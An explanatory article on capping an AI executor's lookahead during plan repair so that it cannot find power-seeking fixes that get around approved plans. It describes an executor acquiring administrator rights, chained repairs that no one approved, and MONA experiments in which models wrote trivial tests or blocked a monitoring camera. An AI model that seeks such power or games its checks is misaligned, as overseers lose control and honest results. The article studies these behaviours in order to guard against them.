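# Short-horizon plan repair as a limit on dangerous search by an AI executor

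## Approved plans and the executor that repairs them

Short-horizon plan repair is a proposed safety restriction on AI systems that carry out long tasks. A person or an AI system draws up a plan, a human or a separate evaluator approves it, and another AI system, the executor, carries it out. The executor needs a way to change the rest of the plan when a step fails, but the restriction lets it look only a few steps ahead when it does so. This is meant to let the executor find modest fixes, such as freeing some disk space, but miss far-reaching ones, such as gaining permanent control of the machines it works on. Engineers already use short planning horizons in control systems and robots, mostly for speed and robustness, but it is less settled whether they also make a capable AI system safer.

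### Who plans, who approves and who acts

Eric Drexler's essay *The Open Agency Model* (2023) clearly describes the division of labour behind the proposal. Drexler contrasts an "open agency" with an older picture of advanced AI, in which a single agent has its own goals, plans internally and perhaps secretly, and then acts. In an open agency, different parts do these jobs. Generative models receive a goal as a prompt and produce many competing plans, most of which the agency discards. Independent critics and evaluators help select one. Task-oriented agents then carry out the selected plan in incremental steps, under a schedule and a budget, while independent monitors follow the results and guide revisions of the plan.

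Drexler's later restatement, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, compares this with how people already run large projects, where planning teams offer alternatives, decision-makers choose, and operational units do jobs with defined scopes and budgets. A space programme can get a spacecraft to the Moon without any one person understanding the whole programme.

Drexler expects this arrangement to improve safety in at least two ways. First, because one component writes the plan and another follows it, the plan must be in a form the second component can read, not just in a model's internal activations. Evaluators can also reject a plan that is badly explained. Second, the arrangement should reduce power-seeking. An agent with an open-ended goal may have reason to gather resources without limit, whereas a bounded task has limits on time and money. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* adds that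 finishing an assignment on time and within budget is not an open-ended objective, and that doing it well means using fewer resources.

That last argument depends on what the budget covers, because a budget restrains the pursuit of power only to the extent that it limits access and permissions. Administrator rights over a server cost no money and may save a lot of time, so an executor could stay within a budget of hours and dollars and still finish the task with far more access than it had at the start.

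A reader who commented on the essay raised a different objection, that the comparison is unfair to single agents. The commenter saw no reason a designer couldn't give one unified agent the same time and budget limits and the same human gatekeeping. The commenter added that advanced systems will probably have many components anyway, and that a system made of well-behaved parts can still move in a direction nobody wants.

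The objection seems right about time and money, since a deadline constrains a single agent as well as it does a team. A limit on foresight is harder to apply to a single agent. An agent must look about 20 steps ahead to write a 20-step plan, so limiting it to three steps would badly impair its planning as well as its repairs. If planning and execution are separate, the planner can look any number of steps ahead, in the open and before approval, and the limit can apply only to the executor. A designer could get a similar result from one agent by limiting its foresight only during repairs, but that amounts to giving the agent two roles.

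The model specifies only roles. Drexler warns that dividing the labour does not limit how competent the system in each role can be, and an arbitrarily capable AI model could fill any of them. The executor may therefore be as good at long-range planning as the planner. If it does not plan far ahead, the reason must be how it is built or run.

### Why a fixed plan fails

An executor that only followed its instructions would raise few of these worries, but it would often fail. Van der Krogt and de Weerdt observe in *Plan Repair as an Extension of Planning* (2005) that a plan can go wrong in more ways than the agent has available actions. They conclude that any agent carrying out a plan should monitor its surroundings and the actual effects of its actions.

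A small experiment in *AEROS* (2026), which proposes a software architecture for robots, compared a robot that planned once with one that replanned after every step. In 100 trials of a short task, a part was misaligned at a rate of 30%. The robot that planned once succeeded in 70% of trials. The one that replanned succeeded in all of them, but took slightly more steps (4.4 on average against 3.7). The 70% is about what one would predict from the misalignment rate alone, so the experiment is little evidence of how often real plans fail. It does show that replanning reliably handled a disturbance that the fixed plan could not.

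Software agents show a similar pattern on messier tasks. In *Plan-and-Act*, Erdogan, Lee and colleagues (2025) split a web-browsing agent into a planner and an executor, both built on large language models, and tested it on 165 tasks across several websites. With a plan fixed at the start, their best executor completed 43.63% of the tasks. When the planner rewrote the plan after each action, it completed 53.94%. An executor without special training gained more, rising from 29.63% to 44.24%. Some of the gain may come from the planner's extra training on examples of replanning.

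A plan can be incomplete without containing any mistake. In one of their examples, the user asks the agent to follow the top contributor to a software project. The agent can't know who that is until it opens the right page, so the original plan can only contain an instruction to identify the person and follow them. The name enters the plan during execution, so approval given at the start can't cover details like this.

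Plans carried out by agents built on language models can also fail because the agents themselves are unreliable. In *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents* (2026), Daneshi, Patra and colleagues use a conventional planner to direct such agents in booking a trip, and they assume that the agents will almost certainly fail or return wrong results at some point. If a booking request does not go through, the agent tries again. If a booking succeeds but breaks the schedule, trying again does not help, because the rest of the plan no longer fits the situation. The system then has to update its description of the situation and produce a corrected plan.

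The executor need not make that correction itself. In the web agent of Erdogan and colleagues, the planner does all the replanning, and the executor only turns the current instruction into clicks and keystrokes. But the new plan goes straight to the executor without passing through an evaluator. If a human had to approve every revision, a 20-step task could require 20 approvals, mostly for trivial changes. Replanning after each action is slow even without approvals, as the developers acknowledge, and one remedy they suggest is to let the executor decide when a new plan is needed. A practical system will probably let the executor repair small failures itself and reserve larger ones for review.

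The executor's authority to repair plans worries people because repair is itself planning, and it happens after approval. The executor may carry out a sequence of actions that the evaluator never saw, so if approval was the safeguard against dangerous plans, repair gives the executor a way around it.

### A records migration with a full disk

Suppose that a company approves a plan for moving its records to a new server. The plan has 20 steps. The executor completes six of them, and step 7, which copies a large batch of files, fails because the storage is full. The executor has three ways to go on:

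| Repair | Length | What the executor gains |
|---|---|---|
| Compress files that it has already copied | One step | Nothing beyond room for the batch |
| Ask the owner of the storage for more space | Two steps | The space that step 7 needs |
| Acquire standing administrator rights over the storage | About eight steps | Lasting control, which would prevent every failure of this kind |

An executor could find the eight-step repair attractive without being malicious. Suppose that compression soon stops helping and that asking takes two steps for each later failure. Acquiring the administrator rights then takes as many steps as asking about four failures, and saves steps from the fifth onwards. An executor that expects only one or two more failures in this migration would not bother, but one that expects to run many migrations, and can plan that far ahead, has an ordinary efficiency reason to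 acquire the rights.

Several terms in this example need exact meanings, because the argument over short-horizon repair turns on them.

A *step* is one action followed by an observation of what happened. The designer chooses how much a single action may do. In the travel system of Daneshi and colleagues, booking a flight is one action in the plan, although the agent that performs it may query a booking service, compare the results and pick a flight that fits the budget. The planner does not control those smaller decisions and, by design, does not represent them. The lengths in the table assume much smaller actions, each the size of one command or one message. If the designer had supplied a single command that grants administrator rights, the longest repair in the table would take only one step.

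*Lookahead*, also called the horizon, is the number of future steps whose results the executor predicts before it chooses what to do. It differs from the length of the plan, because an executor can follow all 20 approved steps while predicting the results of only the next two or three.

A *repair* is a change to the remaining plan, made during execution because a step failed or the situation changed. Repeating the failed copy command is only a retry, because it leaves the plan unchanged. Van der Krogt and de Weerdt divide repair into two operations, removing actions that obstruct the goal and adding actions that lead to it. In their example, someone planning to drive to a meeting finds a flat tyre. A simple repair adds a wheel change and keeps the drive. If the meeting is too important to risk arriving late, a better repair removes the drive and adds a taxi ride.

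They point out that adding actions is much the same as planning. Their method also has no built-in limit on the size of a repair. It first removes a few actions at the edges of the plan and tries to complete what is left. If that fails, it removes more until, if necessary, it has thrown out the whole plan and starts again from nothing. This is sensible for a delivery schedule. But if an executor's authority rests on someone's approval of the original plan, permission to repair that plan, with no further limit, also allows the executor to replace it.

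How often an executor may use that permission depends on what counts as a reason for repair. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025), a study of planners that break large tasks into smaller ones, distinguishes an anomaly, where the world is not in the expected state, from a predicted failure, where the planner can tell that a later part of the plan will no longer work. One definition it compares requires replanning at every anomaly, even though the new plan may be identical to the old one. The full disk is a failure under any definition, but a disk that is merely fuller than expected is an anomaly. An executor permitted to respond to anomalies would have many more opportunities to change its plan.

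A *power-seeking repair* is a repair that gains access, resources or freedom from interruption beyond what the failed step needs. The definition does not depend on motive or on the number of steps. Asking for enough space to hold one batch of files is not power-seeking, because it gains only the resource that step 7 lacks. Gaining standing administrator rights is power-seeking, because those rights outlast the step, cover storage that the migration never touches, and remove the storage owner's chances to refuse.

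### The proposal and the main objection

The proposal is to set a *lookahead cap*, a fixed limit on how many steps ahead the executor may search when it repairs a plan. With a cap of three steps, the executor in the migration can compare compressing files with asking for space. It never works out the situation eight steps away in which it holds administrator rights, so the advantages of that situation give it no reason to head there. If no repair within three steps works, the executor stops and hands the problem back to whoever approves plans. Parts of the idea have precedents. Receding-horizon control, a standard engineering method, plans a few steps ahead, carries out the first and plans again. *I Won't Know Until I Try* (2026), a robotics paper, lists a limited planning horizon among the known ways of adapting to surprises during execution. In AI safety, *An Open Agency Architecture for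 Safe Transformative AI* (2022), a draft that davidad, its author, now regards as largely outdated, has a top-level system delegate tasks that demand a lot of perception to policies with very short time horizons and narrow scope. The top level can then work more abstractly, which keeps the computation manageable. The lookahead cap goes further by using a short horizon to keep power-seeking repairs out of the executor's search.

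The main objection is that a cap applies to each repair separately, while one execution may contain many repairs. This sequence, a *chain of repairs*, can produce results that no single repair in it could. At step 7, the executor might ask for temporary write access to the storage. At step 11, when that access has expired and another copy fails, it might ask for access that renews itself, and at step 15 for the same access on a second machine. Each request takes two steps and responds to a real failure. By the end of the migration, the executor has much of what the eight-step repair would have given it, but nobody has approved the combined result. This could happen because something steered the chain there or because small changes happened to add up.

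## Three ways to keep a repair small

Besides capping lookahead, a designer can keep repairs small by limiting how much of the approved plan the executor changes or how much computation it uses before it acts. An executor tightly limited in one of these three ways may still have great freedom in the other two. The limits are easy to treat as one because robots and spacecraft often work under all three at once.

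### How far ahead the executor looks

Receding-horizon control, which engineers also call model predictive control, is the standard way to act on a limited lookahead. The controller has a model that predicts what each action would do, and it repeats the same cycle until the task ends:

1. Observe the current state, s₀.
2. Use the model to predict where different sequences of n actions would lead. The actions are a₁ to aₙ, and the predicted states that follow them are s₁ to sₙ.
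3. Choose the sequence with the lowest total cost, using the formula below.
4. Carry out a₁, discard the rest of the sequence, and begin the cycle again.

The total cost of a sequence is

c(s₀, a₁) + c(s₁, a₂) + … + c(sₙ₋₁, aₙ) + V(sₙ)

The number n is the lookahead. Each c is the cost of one action in the state where the controller would take it, measured in time, fuel or whatever else the designer wants to save. V is the end-of-horizon score, which control theory calls the terminal cost. It estimates the cost of finishing the task from the state where prediction stops.

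The score is necessary because the other terms count only what the controller uses in the next n steps. Without it, doing nothing would often give the lowest total. Designers can also add hard constraints, such as a rule against deleting any file before copying it. The controller then rejects every sequence that breaks the rule, even if its total is low.

Suppose that the executor in the records migration looks three steps ahead and counts costs in minutes. Each approved step takes five minutes, and so does each step towards administrator rights. The end-of-horizon score allows five minutes for every approved step still to do, and adds 60 minutes if the storage is still full. When step 7 fails, 14 approved steps remain, and the executor can compare these options:

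| Next three steps | Cost of the steps | End-of-horizon score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compress files, copy the batch, carry out step 8 | 10 + 5 + 5 = 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Request space, take up the space, copy the batch | 1 + 30 + 5 = 36 | 65 | 101 |
| Begin the eight-step route to administrator rights | 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 | 70 + 60 = 130 | 145 |

Suppose the executor compresses the files and finds that this freed too little room. It had planned to copy the batch next, but it has discarded that plan. It plans again from the new situation, where further compression would achieve almost nothing, and asks the owner for space. This regular correction is a large part of why the method appeals to engineers, whose models are never exact.

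The route to administrator rights scores badly because prediction stops after three of its eight steps, when the executor has spent 15 minutes and the disk is still full. This result depends on the scoring rule as well as the cap on prediction. If the rule gave enough credit for being close to obtaining the rights, the route would score well.

A system can also have a limited horizon without discarding its plan after every action. *Robust Periodic Planning and Execution for Autonomous Spacecraft* (Pell, Gat and colleagues, 1997) describes software that typically plans two weeks at a time for Deep Space One, a NASA probe. The spacecraft carries out the whole plan, and one task in each plan is to prepare the next one.

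They choose the length of a horizon for practical reasons. The planner can't predict exactly how much thrust a manoeuvre will deliver, so there is little point in planning a long series of manoeuvres in detail. But planning uses scarce processor time, which favours fewer and longer plans.

A short horizon limits what the planner works out at one time, but long-range direction can still come from elsewhere. The spacecraft plans two weeks at a time, yet an engine burn can last three months, across several plans, and a list of goals stored before launch covers the entire mission.

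### How much of the plan the executor may change

If a reviewer has approved 20 steps and the executor changes two of them, most of what the reviewer checked is still in place. A second review can focus on those two steps and their effects on the others. Limiting changes therefore protects the approval more directly than capping lookahead. Radical changes after a trivial upset also confuse the people who use the plan, according to *Stable Plan Repair for State-Space HTN Planning* (Goldman, Kuter and Freedman, 2020).

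One common repair method tries to get back to the old plan. The executor works backwards from the goal to find, for each remaining step, the conditions that must hold for that step and all later ones to succeed. *Plan Commitment* (Babli, Sapena and Onaindia, 2023) calls this minimal set a regressed state. The executor then looks for a bridge, a sequence of new actions that leads from the current situation to one of these states, and follows the old plan from there.

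In the migration, steps 7 to 20 can go ahead once there is room for the batch. Compressing files makes room, so it is a bridge back to step 7. Steps 8 to 20 need the batch to be on the new server, however it got there. If the server can store the batch in compressed form, the executor could send it that way, in place of the failed copy command, and rejoin the plan at step 8.

A planner can also confine a repair to one part of the plan. Goldman and colleagues' SHOPFixer does this for plans that break large tasks into smaller ones. It records which earlier step supplied each condition that a later step needs. When an unexpected event removes a condition, SHOPFixer can use these records to find the first remaining step that needs it, and then replans the larger task one level above that step. If no remaining step needs the condition, SHOPFixer does not change the plan. This confines the repair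 fairly loosely, because SHOPFixer also has to remake its detailed plans for later tasks in the same group.

Neither method limits the number of new steps. The eight steps towards administrator rights also form a bridge back to step 7 and leave all 14 remaining steps intact. To exclude them for being too large, a designer needs a measure of how much a repair changes.

The usual measure comes from Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*. *Plan distance* is the number of steps that appear in one of two plans but not in the other. For an old plan P and a new plan Q:

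distance(P, Q) = (number of steps in P but not in Q) + (number of steps in Q but not in P)

Compressing files adds one step and removes none, so the distance is 1. Sending the batch in compressed form removes the old copy command and adds a new one, so the distance is 2. Asking the owner for space adds two steps, so the distance is also 2. Acquiring administrator rights has a distance of 8. If the executor chose a different server and had to replace all 14 remaining steps, the distance would be 28. A limit of 2 on each repair would allow the first three repairs and exclude the last two. A designer could also set a limit for the whole chain of repairs.

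The designer must decide whether repeated actions count. If the distance depends only on which actions appear in the plan, an executor that has asked for space once can ask ten more times without increasing the distance.

Fox and colleagues compared repairing a failed plan with planning again from scratch. Repair kept the new plan closer to the old one and could also take less computation. Goldman and colleagues later extended the comparison to failures during execution, using over 700 problems from three standard test domains. They ran SHOPFixer and an extended version of the planner Fox and colleagues had used. With both planners, repair kept plans closer to the original than replanning did.

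The speed results were less uniform. SHOPFixer saved substantial time by repairing plans, but the older planner clearly did so in only one domain, manufacturing orders. On 20 planetary rover problems, the older planner's average times for repair and replanning were the same in 18 cases, while repair was slightly faster in one and slightly slower in another. All of these averages were between 0.02 and 0.05 seconds, so the problems were probably too easy to reveal a difference. More generally, Babli and colleagues note that in the worst case, modifying a plan is no more efficient than making a new one.

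*HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* explains that planning researchers call closeness to the old plan "stability", by analogy with control theory. In control theory, a stable system is roughly one that stays near its target or returns to it after a disturbance. The shared word can mislead, because a controller can keep a system stable in this sense while abandoning every action it had planned.

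Plan distance also misses differences that matter for safety. Patrón and Birch (2009) point out in *Plan proximity* that it ignores the order of steps, so a plan to do A and then B is at distance zero from a plan to do B and then A. Suppose the migration includes a step that checks a copy and a later step that deletes the original. An executor could swap these steps without increasing the distance, and might then delete the only good copy.

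Patrón and Birch's measure accounts for order by finding the longest series of steps that both plans contain in the same order. On their scale from 0 to 1, the plans with the two swapped steps differ by 0.5. They also compare the states in which the two plans should end. This second comparison is useful for detecting power-seeking repairs, because the executor's new rights would be part of the final state. But each fact about that state has equal weight. If the description contains a thousand facts and the rights change one of them, the difference is only 0.001.

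Goldman and colleagues object that plan distance treats all substitutions alike. Replacing one truck with another counts as much as replacing the truck with a Venetian water bus. They prefer a measure based on file compression, under which two plans are similar if a compression program can store both in little more space than one. That seems sensible for deliveries, but it could be worse for permissions. A command that grants access for an hour and one that grants it permanently may differ by a single word, so they would probably count as nearly identical.

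Babli and colleagues note that two repairs at the same plan distance may cause different amounts of trouble for others. Their alternative, plan commitment, measures how far a repaired plan departs from the original in the objects it uses, so it favours repairs that keep to the resources the original plan had already booked. In their experiments, agents that repaired plans this way caused fewer avoidable failures in other agents' plans. Such a measure should distinguish compressing files from borrowing another team's disk, even if each takes one step. It might still miss a repair that gains administrator rights over the migration's own storage, because that storage is already in the plan.

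### How much computation the executor may spend

Limits on computation and lookahead are easy to confuse because looking further ahead can take far more computation. Suppose an executor can choose among 100 commands at every step. There are a million sequences of three commands and 10¹⁶ sequences of eight. If it checks a million sequences per second, three steps take one second and eight take over 300 years. For an executor that tries every sequence, a one-second limit on computation in effect limits lookahead to three steps.

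Practical planners rarely try every sequence, and some save much work by reusing earlier searches. D* Lite (Koenig and Likhachev, 2002) does this for robots that cross unfamiliar ground. The robot finds the shortest route on the map it has, sets off, and updates the map when it meets an obstacle. Searching for the whole route again each time would be slow, so D* Lite keeps the distances to the goal that it calculated earlier and corrects them only where the change to the map affects the robot's route.

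Suppose a robot at S can reach its goal, G, in three moves through A and B, or in four moves through C, D and E. It has already calculated the distance to the goal from every point. It moves to A and finds the way to B blocked. The distances from B, C, D and E haven't changed, so the robot has to correct only two. S is now four moves from the goal, and A is five. The robot turns back to S and takes the route through C, D and E.

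D* Lite corrected two distances and kept four, but it still returned a complete route to the goal, the shortest one on the updated map. Incremental replanning saves work by building on an earlier search, and does not by itself limit how far ahead the planner looks.

IDM Lab's *Fast Replanning*, a page about Koenig's research on the subject, lists limited lookahead and the reuse of earlier searches as different ways to make search fast. It adds that methods based on reuse find solutions as good as those from a fresh search with A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. D* Lite builds on Lifelong Planning A*, a method Koenig and Likhachev describe in *Incremental A**. The first search in Lifelong Planning A* is the same as an ordinary A* search, and the later ones are much faster because they reuse parts of the previous search. Planners can also combine short lookahead with a memory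 of earlier searches, which matters for long chains of repairs.

Limiting an AI executor to a small amount of computation may barely reduce how far ahead it can plan. If the executor has access to the search that produced the approved plan, it may be able to correct that search in a fraction of a second and still plan to the end of the migration. If the earlier search included the route to administrator rights, the executor can find that route again with little computation. An executor built on a language model may not need a stored search. If its training data described how administrators usually obtain their rights, it might propose all eight steps immediately.

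The scheduler for NASA's Mars 2020 rover plans a whole Martian day with very little computation. Agrawal, Chi and colleagues describe it in *Proceedings of the 3rd Workshop on Integrated Planning, Acting, and Execution* (2019), edited by Roberts, Vaquero and colleagues. The rover has so little computing power to spare that the scheduler cannot backtrack, which means that once it has placed an activity, it never moves or removes that activity during the same run. It still checks that the battery will have enough charge when the next schedule begins.

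An ambitious choice early on can leave the scheduler too little time or energy for something essential later. For example, it may have to choose between sets of photographs that take 100, 200 or 400 seconds. Agrawal and colleagues propose calculating beforehand how much time and energy the later activities need, so that the scheduler chooses a larger set only if that leaves enough for them. They also propose running the scheduler several times with different options, which imitates backtracking.

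Both remedies would weaken a computing budget imposed for safety. Work done before execution doesn't count against a budget for repairs, and if the budget applies to each run separately, an executor can get more computation by starting another run. To close these gaps, a designer would have to count computation across all runs and control which earlier results the executor can use.

### The same failure under each limit

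Suppose the executor in the migration has a three-step lookahead cap and no other limit. When step 7 fails, it may spend an hour examining three-step sequences. It may also replace the remaining 14 approved steps one by one. The plan distance would then be 28, even though each calculation looked only three steps ahead.

If a plan distance limit of 2 were its only restriction, the executor could predict the results of a repair through the rest of this migration and into later ones. The limit would prevent it from adding eight steps to acquire administrator rights. But if step 12 creates a temporary account for copying files, the executor could replace it with a step that creates a permanent account. That change has a distance of only 2, and the executor might make it for benefits it expects dozens of steps later.

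An executor limited only to one second of computation could retrieve the eight-step route from an earlier search. It could then follow the whole route and replace every part of the approved plan that the new rights made unnecessary.

| Limit | What it restricts | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Lookahead cap | How many future steps the executor predicts before it acts | How much of the plan it changes over several repairs, how much computation it spends, and what the end-of-horizon score rewards |
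| Limit on plan distance | How many steps the executor adds and removes | How far ahead it looks, how much computation it spends, the order of the steps, and how much one new step can do |
| Computing budget | How much work the executor does to find a repair | How long the repair is, how much of the plan it changes, and how far ahead the executor can see by using earlier results |

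## Which power-seeking repairs a short lookahead rules out

A lookahead cap works best against a power-seeking repair that shows no benefit until its last few steps. Counting the possible sequences shows why. Theorems and experiments from reinforcement learning, which trains a system with numerical rewards, help show how far the argument extends.

### Counting the sequences

If the executor can choose among ten actions at every step, there are 1,000 sequences of three actions (10³) and 100 million sequences of eight (10⁸). One of the eight-step sequences is the route to administrator rights. An executor that tries every eight-step sequence will find this route and predict that it makes room for the batch. An executor with a cap of three will try only the first three steps of the route. The disk is still full after those steps, so the executor never scores the route as a success.

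The executor plans again after every action, so the end of the route could still come into view later. If it had already taken the first five steps, the last three would be among the next 1,000 sequences it tries. But it would have to take those five steps without predicting where they lead. An executor that chose its actions at random would do so about once in 100,000 attempts. The odds depend heavily on the cap:

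| Lookahead cap | Sequences to try | Steps to take before the end of the route is in view | Chance of taking them at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7 | 1 in 10 million |
| 3 | 1,000 | 5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 8 | 100 million | 0 | The route is in view from the start |

In the migration, the executor is even less likely to start on the route than if it chose at random. It prefers to compress files or ask the owner for space, because both make visible progress within three steps.

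David Lindner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, made a related argument in an interview with podcast host Daniel Filan. A system that can plan over ten steps has many more ways to trick its overseers than one limited to a single step. Over many steps, it may also reach situations its overseers do not understand, where they have to rely on whatever numerical score they have.

The count assumes that the end-of-horizon score gives no credit for gains made along the way. In the earlier scoring of the migration, the route to administrator rights scored 65 minutes worse than compressing files. If the score gave more than 65 minutes of credit for completing three steps towards those rights, the executor would start on the route without predicting its end.

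### When power is worth having

A longer lookahead would let the executor find the route, but it might still prefer something else. Acquiring power usually takes effort now and brings benefits later, so it is worthwhile only over a long enough period. In the migration, the administrator rights save steps only from the fifth failure onwards. If a copy failed at every fourth step, starting with step 7, the fifth failure would come at step 23, but the migration ends at step 20.

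An executor with a lookahead of eight would therefore find the route and still ask the owner for space. It would choose the rights if it could predict well into the next migration, or if the owner refused and no shorter repair worked. A cap of three would matter as soon as the owner refused, because the executor would then have to stop and hand the problem back.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies mathematically how the tendency to seek power depends on far-sightedness. It measures far-sightedness with a discount rate, γ, between 0 and 1. A reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. For example, a reward eight steps away counts for 1/256 of its value if γ is 0.5, and about 92% if γ is 0.99. An agent considers only the next reward when γ is 0, and only its long-run average reward when γ is 1.

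They define the power of a state s as an average over many possible goals:

power(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R is one possible goal, written as a reward for each state. V* is the highest discounted total that an agent starting in s could earn under that goal. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that reward. The factor in front converts the total into an average per step.

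Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent could also move to one other state and stay there, it could choose the state with the higher reward, and the power would be 2/3. Neither figure depends on the discount rate, because the second state is only one step away.

Some of the theorems therefore also apply to short-sighted agents. Suppose everything an agent could do after action B has a counterpart after action A, and A also leaves other options open. Under certain conditions, A is then optimal for at least as many goals as B, whatever the discount rate. This comparison counts every way of rearranging a goal's rewards among the states. The two actions can tie, though. For example, if the discount rate γ is 0 and the rewards are random, the agent has no reason to prefer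 A. Turner and colleagues also acknowledge that few environments have the close symmetries these theorems need.

Turner and colleagues' results on shutdown hold in more environments, but only when γ is 1. For most goals, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward does best to avoid a state it can never leave, because it has more options elsewhere. In Pac-Man, dying leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of other outcomes open, so staying alive is best under most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states. Turner and colleagues conjecture but do not prove that agents with γ close to 1 also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

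The theorems are consistent with the case for a lookahead cap when the benefits of power arrive late, as they do with rights that would save work in future migrations. They don't support the cap as a safeguard against seeking power that is one step away. A proof that far-sighted agents avoid shutdown also doesn't establish that short-sighted agents accept it. Finally, the theorems describe how perfectly optimal agents behave across many goals, whereas an executor is imperfect and has one score, which its designers chose.

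A cap on lookahead is also stricter than a discount rate. With γ at 0.5, a large enough reward eight steps away could still change an agent's choice, but a three-step cap gives that reward no weight unless the end-of-horizon score reflects it.

### Training with a short horizon

Experimental evidence comes from *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a method of training AI systems with short horizons called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The method aims to prevent reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward through behaviour its designers would reject if they understood it. The paper focuses on hacks that need several steps, where an early action sets up an undeserved reward later. A long power-seeking repair has a similar structure, since its early steps are worth taking only for what they make possible.

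In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system learns to choose the action at step t that leads to the highest total of present and future rewards:

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … until the end of the task

MONA replaces the future rewards with an approval score, A:

rₜ + Aₜ

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The system can still learn to take actions whose benefits come much later, but only if the overseer can see in advance why they are useful.

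Farquhar and colleagues also describe a version between these two extremes, which counts the rewards of m further steps and then adds the approval:

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γᵐrₜ₊ₘ + Aₜ₊ₘ₊₁

This has the same form as the total a receding-horizon controller calculates, except that it adds up rewards instead of costs. The approval takes the place of the end-of-horizon score.

Their main theorem concerns what they call control incentives. Roughly, an agent has a control incentive over something if controlling it could get the agent more reward. The researchers find these incentives by drawing a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and looking for paths from an action to a reward the agent is trying to maximise. In ordinary training, an action affects the next state, which affects all later states and rewards. All those rewards count, so the agent has an incentive to control all these states and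 rewards.

With MONA, the agent does not count the rewards of later steps when it chooses its current action, so it has a control incentive only over the current state, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. It may still have reason to mislead the overseer about what it is doing now, but it has no reason to prepare a deception for later.

The theorem covers only the one-step method. When the total includes several steps, rewards beyond the horizon can still affect it indirectly by shaping how the agent will act at the next steps. Farquhar and colleagues find the consequences hard to predict, but expect them to be milder than those of ordinary training.

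### What the experiments found

In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests for a solution, and another model rated whether they were valid and correct. It then wrote the solution and earned a reward for passing its own tests. The rater had no instructions to consider how thorough the tests were, so the first model could cheat by writing tests that were correct but trivial to pass. The researchers had told the first model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it.

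After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training was cheating heavily. Given a problem that required sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and a solution that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA called a standard sorting function.

Both models had the same sources of reward. With MONA, however, the reward for passing the tests did not influence how the model learned to write them. The model with ordinary training earned more of the reward measured during training, but its solutions did worse on a separate set of thorough tests.

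Lindner, who worked on MONA, told Filan that the rater probably favoured fuller tests even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. He thinks this is probably the main reason the MONA model did not write trivial tests. If so, the short horizon removed the incentive to cheat, but the model's reason to write fuller tests came from the rater. Likewise, if a harmful repair and a harmless one look equally good within three steps, a lookahead cap gives the executor no reason to choose the harmless one.

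An experiment on loan decisions had a similar result: ordinary training produced a multi-step hack and MONA did not.

Both of these tasks had only two steps. For longer plans, the researchers used Camera Dropbox, a game on a four-by-four grid. The agent earns one point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. The designers want it to push in one box and stop. A camera monitors the hole and ends the game when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera's view with a box, then push both boxes into the hole for twice the reward.

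The researchers varied the horizon from one step to 50, the maximum length of a game. They based the approval for each action on how well it would serve an agent that played as intended. With accurate approval, an agent with a one-step horizon did not learn to block the camera, but tampering became more likely as the horizon grew.

When the researchers added random errors to the approval, agents with short horizons failed at the task more often, and good performance required a longer horizon. Agents with longer horizons therefore tended to perform better but also to tamper more. Even with large errors, though, agents performed well without tampering at some horizons.

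The range of safe horizons depended on how elaborate the tampering had to be. When the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera, it could have a longer horizon and still avoid tampering, as expected from the count of sequences. But Farquhar and colleagues note that designers will not know in practice how complex a hack has to be, so they must guess conservatively. A cap of three leaves plenty of margin against an eight-step route to administrator rights, but there may be a shorter route that nobody has found.

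To test whether MONA works only by keeping the agent from discovering the trick, the researchers used it to train an agent that always tampered. The agent stopped tampering and learned to play as intended, so the change in incentives had an effect of its own.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures for a version of the game with a neural network agent. With ordinary training, the agent tampered with the camera in 91.5% of cases and played as intended in 7.7%. With MONA and exact approval, it tampered in 0.0% of cases and played as intended in 99.9%. Heath took these figures from data released with the original study, so they confirm the study's reported results but are not an independent replication.

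The exact approval in this game comes from a complete solution, which the overseer of a real task would not have. Heath therefore tried approval learned from examples. One model predicted intended behaviour, another predicted tampering, and the difference between the predictions served as approval. The best agent trained this way did not tamper either, but it played as intended in only 11.9% of cases.

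That result comes from one run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original study. Heath points out that an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to tamper, so the absence of tampering is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The low success rate may be equally uninformative, because longer training might have raised it.

### From training to search at run time

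MONA shortens the horizon used in training, whereas a lookahead cap shortens how far ahead the executor searches while it works, and neither limit implies the other. Farquhar and colleagues note that a system trained with a short horizon can still act coherently over a long one, as when a language model trained to predict one word at a time writes whole paragraphs. They also warn that a model given a consistent character by its developers may pursue hacks that reinforcement learning never encouraged.

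A cap on search does not undo what an executor learned in training. Suppose an executor's ordinary training included thousands of long migrations, and the runs in which it obtained broad access early usually went well. It might then request broad access whenever a copy fails, without searching ahead. Limiting its search to three steps would not prevent this, because the habit was learned from the results of much longer runs.

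The cap is therefore most effective when the executor chooses actions by explicit search, with a model that predicts the results of each action and a program that counts the steps. An executor built on a language model may instead propose an action directly, and its designers can't count how many future steps went into that proposal. Training such an executor with a short horizon may be the more practical way to apply the idea.

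The reasoning behind the theorem on control incentives carries over to explicit search. If the executor adds up costs over only three steps, the eighth step can affect its choice only through the end-of-horizon score. That score matters as much for an executor as the choice of approval does for MONA.

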